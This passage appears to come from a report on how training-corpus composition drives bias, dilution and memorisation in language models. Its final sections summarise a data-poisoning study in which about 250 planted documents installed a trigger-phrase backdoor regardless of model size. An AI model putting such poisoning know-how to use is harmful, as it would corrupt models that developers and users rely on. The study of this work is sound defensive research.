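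The two versions of C4 allow a check on the formula for odds. The blocklist kept 58% of documents in African American Language and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English, a ratio of 0.62. African American Language made up 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied, and multiplying that share by 0.62 gives 0.07%, the share both teams found in the finished corpus. Since the share was already so low before the blocklist, most of the shortage arose in the crawl or the earlier filters.

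Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English. Unexpectedly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Length may explain part of the gap, because the texts in African American Language were about a third shorter on average. Most filters treated transcripts of ordinary conversation better than song lyrics or tweets, but these transcripts are rare on the web. For African American Language, the source of the text may matter more than how developers filter it.

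Deas and colleagues compare these shares with US demographics, but not every Black American speaks African American Language, and those who do may not use it on a company website or in a news article. A fair share of web writing in African American Language would therefore be lower than Black Americans' share of the population, though it would be hard to argue that it is as low as 0.03%.

Even these small shares are probably overestimates. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts to which the dialect model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in the finished C4 that did contain such features, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to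 be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from companies imitating the dialect to sell things.

The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly ever agreed on which texts, so that figure is unreliable. The finding about imitation is more reliable because the readers agreed well on who sounded like a native speaker. Adding more text of this kind would make the dialect more common in the corpus but the portrayal of its speakers less accurate.

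### What larger crawls do add

The number of documents of a given kind can grow a great deal even when their share of the corpus hardly changes. Dolma contains 3.1 million documents in African American Language, eleven times as many as C4. If a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a dialect or a rare fact, a larger corpus helps even if everything else in it grows too.

The clearest evidence for dilution comes from the mix of languages. English makes up roughly 50–60% of the web but supplied about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, according to figures collected in Nayeem and Rafiei's *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Some newer open corpora, such as HPLT 3.0, have an English share close to the web's. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) lists the English FineWeb at over 15 trillion tokens and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2,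 at over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script.

That did broaden the corpus, but it came from a decision to collect other languages. A developer who crawls more pages but keeps only the English ones does not gain that breadth. Keeping only English can do substantial harm, at least for models that learn from images and text. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which restricting the data to English weakened a model's cultural knowledge and its performance for under-represented socioeconomic groups, while raising its scores on Western-centred tests.

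As English corpora have grown, the balance between American and British usage has changed little. Nayeem and Rafiei counted both members of 1,813 matched pairs, such as words that end in "-ize" in one variety and "-ise" in the other. For the pairs that differ in spelling, the American form made up 75.1% of uses in C4 (156 billion tokens), 77.3% in RefinedWeb (600 billion) and 77.3% in a sample of Dolma. The share varied more with the kind of text. It was 72.9% in Wikipedia and 86.8% in a collection of self-published books. It is unclear whether an even split is the right reference for judging bias, because Americans far outnumber Britons, but schools and governments in India, Nigeria and many other countries also follow British conventions.

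Adding languages to a corpus does not necessarily widen the range of countries it covers. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of the countries that language datasets represent, found that 89.2% of Chinese-language records related to China. The language alone does not identify a country for English, Spanish or Arabic, so a corpus could gain a lot of Spanish text but very little about Bolivia. Image captions are also concentrated on a few countries. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that, among captions that could be matched to a country, the United States came first in several large collections, with 13.6% of the matches in DataComp-1B and 21.2% in RedCaps. The other leading countries were mostly in North America and Europe or were large Asian economies, and many countries hardly appeared.

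### When growth brings in worse text

A corpus can also grow because its makers accept material that they previously rejected. The usual example is a pair of datasets, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, which contain about 400 million and 2.3 billion images from the web with their captions. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller one and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran these through a program called pysentimiento, which gives each text three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets particular people, and that it is aggressive. They then calculated

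hate content rate = 100 × (captions with any of the three above 0.5) / (captions sampled)

The rate of flagged captions was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. Birhane and colleagues describe this as a rise of nearly 12%, which is a relative figure. An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), calculates it by subtracting the high end of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304%) from the low end for the larger one (0.341%), then dividing the result by 0.304%. This method is cautious, as the central estimates give a relative rise of 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 0.046 percentage points, or about 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000. Because the second dataset was so much larger, the estimated total rose from about 1.2 million flagged captions to about 8 million.

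The difference is too large to be sampling error, but its cause is unclear. LAION's makers kept an image only if another model gave its caption a high enough score for matching it, and they lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention that this lower threshold may explain the difference, or that the larger crawl may have drawn more heavily on poor-quality parts of the web. With only two datasets, which differ in both size and threshold, nobody can separate these effects. The audit is good evidence that this expansion made the text slightly worse, but weak evidence that larger datasets generally contain a higher proportion of hate.

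The detector also makes mistakes. It assigned a 0.90 probability of hate to a caption with the complaint that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call a political opinion. When a detector flags only three texts in a thousand, even a low rate of false alarms can account for much of the total. The true relative rise is larger than the reported one if false alarms are equally common in both datasets, but smaller if the larger dataset simply has more captions about politics.

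Captions are also a special kind of text. They are short, have little context and went through a filter that compares them with pictures, which has no counterpart in the making of a text corpus. The result therefore does not show what happened between, say, C4 and Dolma. (The earlier version of the audit also tested image models trained on the two datasets, which a later section covers.)

### The diversity hypothesis

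The evidence so far fits an idea from linguistics. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, whether or not its makers have thought about which one. They define a variety as a population of texts that share external features: who produced them (dialect), in what setting (register) and when (period). Scottish novels by women in the twentieth century are a variety, and so is English as a whole. A corpus is a sample from a variety.

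They point out that a model would not keep improving if its developer trained it repeatedly on the same dataset, so extra text must help through the new patterns it usually brings. They hypothesize that more data will keep improving performance as long as it also widens the range of dialects and registers in the corpus. If so, an experiment that compares models trained on different amounts of text cannot reveal the limits of scale unless it also measures diversity. The LAION comparison has a similar weakness, because the selection of the text changed along with the amount.

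Grieve and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the hypothesis is about performance in general. It applies more easily to some kinds of bias than to others. A model trained on more British English should better understand what a British user means by "boot", and the same should hold for any dialect that is scarce in the corpus. Stereotypes are harder to address this way because they depend on what everyone writes about a group. Grieve and colleagues argue that models portray some groups badly partly because those groups have little chance to portray themselves in the training data. They concede that a perfectly representative corpus of English would still contain racist text, because some English text is racist, and suggest that developers could give some varieties extra weight.

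A hypothetical example shows how much text by a group's own members it might take to dilute stereotypes about the group. Suppose a corpus mentions the group 1,000 times. Outsiders wrote 950 of the mentions, 40% of them stereotyped, and members wrote the other 50, none of them stereotyped. Stereotyped mentions then make up 38% of the total. If the whole corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of writers, the share stays at 38%. If only the members' text grows tenfold, the share falls to about 26%. Halving the original share to 19% would take 1,050 mentions by members, 21 times as many as at the start, even if outsiders added no new text.

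## How word frequencies become learned associations

If crawling and filtering leave a corpus in which 70% of the mentions of an occupation refer to men, training determines how that share affects a model's behavior. Researchers first studied this step in programs much simpler than today's language models. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined GloVe, which represents each word in a corpus as a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. GloVe learns these vectors without definitions. It counts how often each pair of words appears close together, then adjusts the vectors to reproduce those counts as closely as possible. "Tulip" and "daffodil" appear near the same words, so they end up with similar vectors.

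The questions came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing keys, and they are faster when the two categories that share a key seem to belong together, such as flowers and pleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with similarities between vectors. Suppose X is a set of flowers, Y a set of insects, A a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones. Then

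association of a word = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

effect size = (average association in X − average association in Y) / standard deviation across X and Y

In the word vectors, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were. The same was true of names common among European Americans compared with names common among African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Other associations were accurate, such as those reflecting how many men and women work in each occupation. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) reports that the vectors were trained on a corpus of 840 billion words, so chance variation in a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

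The effect sizes should be interpreted with some caution. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The formula also divides by the spread among the words, so a small but consistent difference can give a large effect size.

### Association beyond chance

Raw co-occurrence counts are a poor measure of association because common words appear near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

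PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of zero means that two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of actual to predicted co-occurrences. In an invented corpus of a million sentences, "nurse" and "surgeon" each appear in 2,000, "caring" in 5,000 and "the" in 600,000. By chance, "nurse" and "caring" would appear together in 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 sentences.

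| Pair | Sentences with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, caring | 60 | 10 | 6 | 2.58 |
| surgeon, caring | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| nurse, the | 1,260 | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.07 |

"Nurse" appears with "the" 21 times as often as with "caring", but only "caring" is strongly associated with "nurse". The stereotype appears as a two-bit difference between how strongly "caring" is associated with "nurse" and with "surgeon", which means "caring" is four times as common in sentences about nurses as in sentences about surgeons.

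Adding more text of the same mix leaves these ratios, and therefore the PMI values, unchanged, but it removes accidental associations. Suppose "cooper" appears in only 20 of the million sentences, so the number expected to also contain "caring" by chance is 0.1. A single sentence about a caring cooper then gives a ratio of 10 and a PMI of 3.3, higher than for nurses. With a hundred times as much text, the expected number is 10, and if only chance connects the words, the actual count will be close to 10 and the PMI close to zero.

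Adding unrelated text to a corpus raises the PMI of word pairs already in it. If a developer adds nine million lines of program code that don't contain "nurse", "surgeon" or "caring", the expected count for "nurse" and "caring" falls from 10 to 1, and their PMI rises to 5.9. The PMI for "surgeon" and "caring" rises by the same amount, to 3.9. The gap is still two bits because corpus size cancels out of the comparison. A rising PMI is therefore weak evidence of a strengthening stereotype unless the gap between groups also widens.

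### From counts to predictions

A language model does not store a table of counts. In a simplified version, it has one vector for the text so far (the context) and one for each word that could come next. Each word's score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results, and a formula then converts the scores into probabilities. When training reveals the actual next word, it moves that word's vector towards the context:

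change in word vector = step size × (1 − probability the model gave the word) × context vector

It also moves every other word's vector away from the context, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word.

Suppose the vectors have two entries. The context "The nurse was" is (1.0, 0.0), "The midwife was" is (0.9, 0.3) and "The plumber was" is (0.1, 0.9). The next word after "The nurse was" turns out to be "caring", to which the model had given a probability of 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the vector for "caring" changes by

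0.1 × 0.9 × (1.0, 0.0) = (0.09, 0.0)

The score for "caring" then rises by 0.09 after "The nurse was", by 0.081 after "The midwife was" and by 0.009 after "The plumber was". The model is now more likely to describe a midwife as caring, even if the corpus contains no sentence that does so. Earlier updates had made the contexts for nurses and midwives similar because both words occur near "ward", "patient" and "shift".

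A real model's vectors have thousands of entries, and training also adjusts the numbers in the dozens of layers that the context vector passes through. Training on one sentence still affects predictions for others, because the model uses many of the same numbers for both. This makes dilution harder to calculate than the mixing formula for a single occupation suggests. Even-handed text about midwives may reduce a skew about nurses, and a large amount of skewed text about nurses may undo the effect of balancing the text about midwives.

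### Diseases, corpora and patients

To test whether a model follows its corpus or the world, researchers need a subject on which the two differ. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) used diseases. The study counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus. It then scored ten wordings of sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by the model's average score. For 15 of the diseases, the study also ranked the groups by real prevalence, using official US survey data.

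They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on seven of them have a tau of 0.4. Zero means no relationship.

For models trained only on The Pile, tau against real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. Tau against the counts in The Pile was usually higher, especially for gender, but the models still matched the corpus only loosely. For race and ethnicity, the group a model ranked first was often not the one that The Pile mentions most with the disease. For gender, larger models generally followed The Pile less closely than smaller ones. The match was also no closer for diseases with many mentions than for diseases with few, which is hard to reconcile with any simple theory in which more mentions bring a model nearer to the corpus.

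Part of the mismatch may come from the counting method. White people had the highest count for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the method also counted the "white" in "white blood cells". Raw counts also depend heavily on how common each group's name is. If "white" appears near a disease 10,000 times when chance predicts 12,000, and "Indigenous" appears 300 times when chance predicts 100, white people rank first by raw count, but Indigenous people rank first by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares observed counts with chance. The models might match The Pile more closely under a better measure of association.

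### Common facts and rare ones

Frequency also affects whether a model learns a fact at all. Most facts are in the "long tail", meaning that each appears only a few times. *Pythia* cites 2022 work by Kandpal and colleagues that linked a model's ability to answer a factual question to how often the relevant people, places or things appear in its training corpus.

*Pythia* then tested when the correlation between frequency and accuracy appears, counting only the text that each checkpoint had already processed. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, it appeared on trivia and arithmetic after about 45% of training. Smaller models mostly lacked it, and those with fewer than a billion parameters did badly on both common and rare items. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth widened as training went on. A model apparently needs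 a certain capacity before frequency makes much difference, and further training then helps common items most.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found, across many languages, that the frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. The correlation appeared early in training, unlike in *Pythia*, but it also grew stronger over time.

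A model can also recognise a fact more easily when it is stated in one direction than in the other. He, He and colleagues (*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, 2025) counted names in Dolma and questioned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model about marriages, siblings, twinned towns and shared borders. These relations are all symmetric, so if one person is married to another, the second is also married to the first. The table shows how often the model confirmed a real marriage when one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times.

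| Mentions of the less famous spouse | Famous spouse named first | Less famous spouse named first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both names had more than 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference. He and colleagues conjecture that famous people tend to be the subjects of sentences, so in the training text an obscure name often follows a famous one but seldom precedes it. These scores cover only true statements, so a model that answers "yes" more often whenever a famous name comes first would produce much the same pattern.

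If frequency itself causes the asymmetry, larger corpora should reduce it, because they move more names out of the lowest frequency band. But the table compares different people within one corpus, so it doesn't show what would happen to the same people in a larger one. Many names would still be rare, since even in Dolma, about two-thirds of the English names that He and colleagues looked up had fewer than 1,000 mentions.

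Enlarging a corpus also helps less when the missing material rarely reaches the web. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models understood clinical jargon better if it was common in their corpora, but jargon that doctors use constantly in patient notes was often rare in those corpora. A larger crawl would presumably add more health websites long before it added many private medical records.

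### Why rare groups get generic descriptions

With little text about a group, a model has to rely more on text about groups that seem similar. A standard formula for combining scarce evidence with a general expectation shows the effect:

estimate = (n × share in the group's own text + m × share for similar groups) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of mentions of the group, and m is the weight of the general expectation, measured in imaginary mentions. Suppose 60% of mentions of work on a certain island are about sheep farming, compared with 10% for islands in general, and m is 100. With 25 mentions of the island, the estimate is 20%, so a story set there will probably be about fishing or tourism. With 2,500 mentions, it is 58%. The estimate based on 25 mentions is both less accurate and more generic because most of it comes from other islands.

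Language models do not use this formula, but shared vectors have a similar effect, as the midwife example shows. The rankings in *Cross-Care* fit the prediction. In the survey data, diseases were often most prevalent among Indigenous people. But the models trained on The Pile seldom ranked any group except Black or white people first, ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, and ranked Pacific Islanders last. Their rankings were much the same whatever the disease. This evidence is indirect because it comes from rankings rather than descriptions, and the wording of the test sentences may also have favoured common words.

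In this case, a larger corpus can correct an error, but it cannot correct a consistent 70/30 skew. A hundred times as much text about the island makes the model's description more specific, provided the new text is accurate. If nearly all of that text is news reports about one shipwreck, the model will learn a specific but misleading description.

### What counts leave out

A correlation between corpus counts and model outputs does not prove that the counts caused the outputs. Famous marriages, for example, appear often in web text, but also in quiz questions and probably in post-training examples, so a model could have learned them from any of these sources. When the corpus matches reality, as it does on the sex of most nurses, the correlation also cannot show whether the model learned from co-occurrence or from plain statements of fact.

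Counts also don't capture what a sentence means. "Nurses are no more caring than surgeons" adds to the count of "nurse" appearing with "caring", just as a stereotype would. Jia and colleagues had to separate documents that support disputed medical claims from those that debunk them, because both kinds contain the same keywords. They found that a noticeable share of documents in the corpora supported such claims, which models can then repeat.

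For the same reason, a model whose associations differ from the raw counts may still have learned them from its corpus. Larger models matched the gender counts in The Pile less closely, perhaps because they had learned finer patterns that a 250-token window misses, such as who is the patient and who is the doctor. They may also have applied associations from similar diseases, or just made different mistakes. *Cross-Care* cannot distinguish these explanations. Later sections cover two similar comparisons, one on gender and occupation in Dolma and one that tracks co-occurrence and bias scores across checkpoints.

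Stronger evidence comes from changing the text and seeing whether the model changes with it.

### State media as a causal test

China's government sends newspapers scripted articles to print. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 of these articles, along with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved news. They call all of it state-coordinated media. They searched for its wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in many languages. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles that human readers would generally suspect copying.

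About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated wording. The share was much higher on subjects the government cares about. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, which corresponds to a pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 1 to 3.9 bits between the keyword and state-coordinated wording. Adding Chinese web pages about football would lower the overall share but not the share among political documents, and a model's answer to a question about the Communist Party depends mainly on text about the Communist Party. Removing official websites would not help much either, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

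To test for a causal effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and ordinary web pages with no sign of state coordination. Every version then received the same post-training in English. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each version's answers to 144 political questions were more favourable to China's government than those of a version without the extra Chinese text. If GPT-4o judged them more favourable 50% of the time, that would mean no change.

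After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also pushed its answers in that direction, but less. Comparing the results with theirs separates the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes both without extra training and after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy.

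The effect also appeared in languages that were not in the added text. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which is also their order by number of tokens shared with simplified Chinese. Even answers in English changed somewhat. One would expect this if sentences in different languages use some of the same internal numbers, and it is difficult to explain if the model had only memorised Chinese phrases.

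The test has an important weakness as a guide to real training, because the model processed the scripted articles last and all together, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. In commercial training, such articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The experiment therefore shows that scripted text can shift a model, but not how large the shift is in practice. It also did not test whether adding independent Chinese journalism would reverse the shift.

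Commercial models show the expected pattern. Research assistants blindly compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China and chose the answer to the Chinese version of the question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Among 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, models were more favourable to the government in that language than in English in those with less press freedom. The main results held when Waight and colleagues repeated the audits with newer models for a companion website.

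These comparisons are also correlations. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects the choice of training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules, and that outsiders have trouble separating these influences. The effect of model size is unclear too. The lean in Chinese was stronger in larger commercial models (84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o judging both), whereas larger models in *Cross-Care* followed their corpus less closely on gender. But the commercial models probably differ in training data as well as size, and their developers have not published that data.

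Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it produces a lot of text, repeats its phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and mostly limited to one country. Adding more English text would then do little to dilute the skew in that language. Censorship worsens the skew by removing text that could dilute it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language pages by topic because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. On those topics, a larger crawl of Russian websites will mostly add pages that agree with the government.

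## Repetition, memorisation and rare material

Many Chinese newspapers print scripted articles in almost the same words, so a model may memorise a passage, storing the specific text and reproducing it. The model may also learn the slant, which other articles express in different words, and apply it in sentences that no newspaper printed. It learns the slant from many different texts, through the process that turns co-occurrence into association.

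The difference matters when a developer tries to remove a skew. Suppose 500 of the 870 masculine sentences in the earlier carpenter example are copies of one joke. Deleting all but one copy leaves 501 of the 1,000 sentences, 371 of them masculine, so the masculine share falls from 87% to 74%. If 500 people had each told the joke in their own words, a program that looks for copied text would find nothing to delete, and the share would stay at 87%.

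### What makes a model store a passage

The best-known measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave a model the opening of a passage from its training corpus and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly used GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile. The share of passages a model could reproduce rose with the logarithm of three quantities: the size of the model, the number of times the passage appeared in the corpus, and the length of the opening. For model size the fit was almost perfect:

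share reproduced = constant + 19 percentage points × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The largest model reproduced 33% of the test passages when given their first 50 tokens, and 65% when given the first 450. A short question therefore draws out only part of what a model has stored, and a bias test made of short sentences would miss most stored passages.

These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile. To check that the models were not just good at guessing, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of the test passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

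These relationships are less consistent in other models. Google's T5 models learn by filling in deleted words, and one memorised 3.5% of the passages that appeared 100 times in its corpus. A GPT-Neo model of about the same size memorised 53.6%, although the two tests differed slightly. T5 models also memorised a larger share of the passages repeated about 140 times than of those repeated about 180 times, because many of the less repeated ones were mostly blank space. However, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still lists repetition, model capacity and context as the factors that increase memorisation.

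Carlini and colleagues concluded that when duplicates skew a corpus, larger models are more likely to learn the skew. That is plausible, but they measured exact copying. A model that can complete a sexist joke from its first half does not necessarily make carpenters male in the stories it writes.

### What deduplication removes

If repetition drives memorisation, deleting repeats should reduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used two methods to find repeats. One sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts identical passages next to each other, then deletes repeated strings of at least 50 tokens. The other finds nearly identical documents by comparing their sets of five-token sequences, then confirms each match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other.

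| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news sites) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The C4 corpus still contained 61,036 copies of one 61-word sentence about wedding designs after a simple round of deduplication. Models trained on a more thoroughly deduplicated version produced memorised passages about a tenth as often as models trained on the original, and predicted new text at least as well.

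Carlini and colleagues tested these models and found that removing exact repeats from C4 cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that had originally appeared fewer than 35 times. It made no difference for passages that had appeared more than about 100 times. They suspect that these passages had so many slightly different copies that the process always missed some.

Near-copies contribute to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) further trained four small models on text containing 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They measured how much each altered version strengthened memorisation of the original, on a scale where an exact copy counts as 1.

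| Change to the copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 15% replaced with random words | 0.43 |
| 50% replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 0.13–0.34 |

Randomly replacing words in a passage damages its meaning more than paraphrasing does, but models trained on the altered copies memorise the original more strongly. Memory for exact wording therefore depends mostly on shared words. In SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus already deduplicated by document, a passage with 1,000 exact copies typically had about 4,000 near-copies as well. If each near-copy adds at least 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, the near-copies together contribute more than twice as much as the exact copies. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that are nearly identical except for the name. Deleting repeated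 strings of 50 tokens would still leave thousands of looser copies of each such passage.

Training on paraphrases does little to help a model memorise exact wording, but it can teach the model the content. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted invented biographies into the pretraining text of several models, either as exact copies or as paraphrases. When a biography had appeared many times, the larger model was better at recalling facts from the person's name alone if it had trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. However, a model trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals.

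People mostly repeat stereotypes in their own words, so standard deduplication will miss most of that repetition. Repetition in varied wording may also be the kind that teaches a model the content best. Some researchers have proposed deleting passages with similar meanings. That would catch retellings of one joke, but two unrelated stories that both have a male carpenter are not duplicates in any useful sense. A developer would have to delete a lot of ordinary text to remove the skew this way.

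### Capacity and the size of the corpus

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so a growing corpus must eventually contain more than the model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that limit. They count a text as memorised only to the extent that the trained model predicts it better than a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the language:

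memorised bits = bits the reference model needs to encode the text − bits needed when the trained model is also available

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 70, the trained model has memorised 30 bits. If the trained model also needs 100, it has memorised nothing, even if it can produce the sentence fluently.

When small models were trained on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, the amount they memorised rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Meta's Llama 3 model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit of capacity. This figure is an extrapolation, since the models used to measure capacity had at most 20 million parameters.

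They then trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. One theory is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to use what they have in common. With enough data, a model could complete passages from its training set no more often than unseen ones, so its correct completions came from general patterns.

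This helps privacy but does not obviously reduce bias. Predicting "he" after "carpenter" takes little capacity and improves predictions across thousands of texts, so a model short of capacity is more likely to retain that pattern than the details of one carpenter's blog. Larger corpora should therefore reduce memorisation of particular prejudiced passages much more than they reduce widespread stereotypes. This is an inference from the capacity results of Morris and colleagues, who did not measure bias.

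The results also describe average passages in a corpus without repeats. Memorising a repeated passage is more useful because the model has to predict it many times. Wei and colleagues inserted the same passages, each appearing up to 256 times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. In nearly all tests, an 8-billion-parameter model memorised less of this material after training on the larger corpus. Adding other text therefore dilutes specific passages if the number of copies stays fixed.

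Model size and timing also affected the result. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised passages after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter models, so making a model larger can offset some of the dilution. Models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they memorised passages confined to the last quarter more strongly than the same number spread throughout.

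Studies disagree on whether models memorise rare material more readily than common material. Morris and colleagues found that the most memorised texts contained unusual words. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports that models memorise sequences of common words more easily, although in its own figures text of middling frequency scores slightly better than the most common text. The studies also measure memorisation differently, because Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model could have predicted and *Memory Dial* does not. If Morris and colleagues are right, a model's knowledge of a rarely mentioned group may consist partly of a few memorised passages, which are a poor basis for describing the group in general.

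### Planted documents and a growing corpus

Planting text that teaches a model a new behaviour is a sharper test of dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker must control a certain share of a model's corpus to corrupt it, or only a certain number of documents. Their planted documents taught a model to write gibberish after one rare phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

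They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random points in the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. Three runs of each combination gave 72 models, trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The table shows the 250-document case at about 20 tokens per parameter.

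| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Tokens per planted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The effect was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, although planted documents made up a share of its training data more than twenty times smaller. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the rare phrase meant noticeably broken text, and with 250 planted documents perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 planted documents, the attack did not succeed. The behaviour also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had processed similar numbers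 of planted documents.

The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, so adding clean text did not protect the larger models. If a fixed share of the training data had been necessary, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents to match the smallest.

However, the larger corpora were used to train larger models, which learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that greater model size may have offset some of the dilution. In pretraining, they varied the amount of text at a fixed model size only for the smaller models, and the effect stayed similar across a fourfold range. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They trained an existing assistant further on a mixture of clean and planted examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

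Further training on clean text did weaken a related behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a rare phrase appeared, then continued training on clean text alone. The behaviour faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted text into training. They did not test whether any of these behaviours would survive post-training.

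This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus weakened the memory of inserted passages. The difference may be because Wei and colleagues tested for particular strings, each of which had to compete for storage, whereas the documents planted by Souly and colleagues varied in wording and all taught one simple rule. A strong effect can also hide some weakening, since a model that writes complete gibberish cannot get much worse. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

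### Why stereotypes are different

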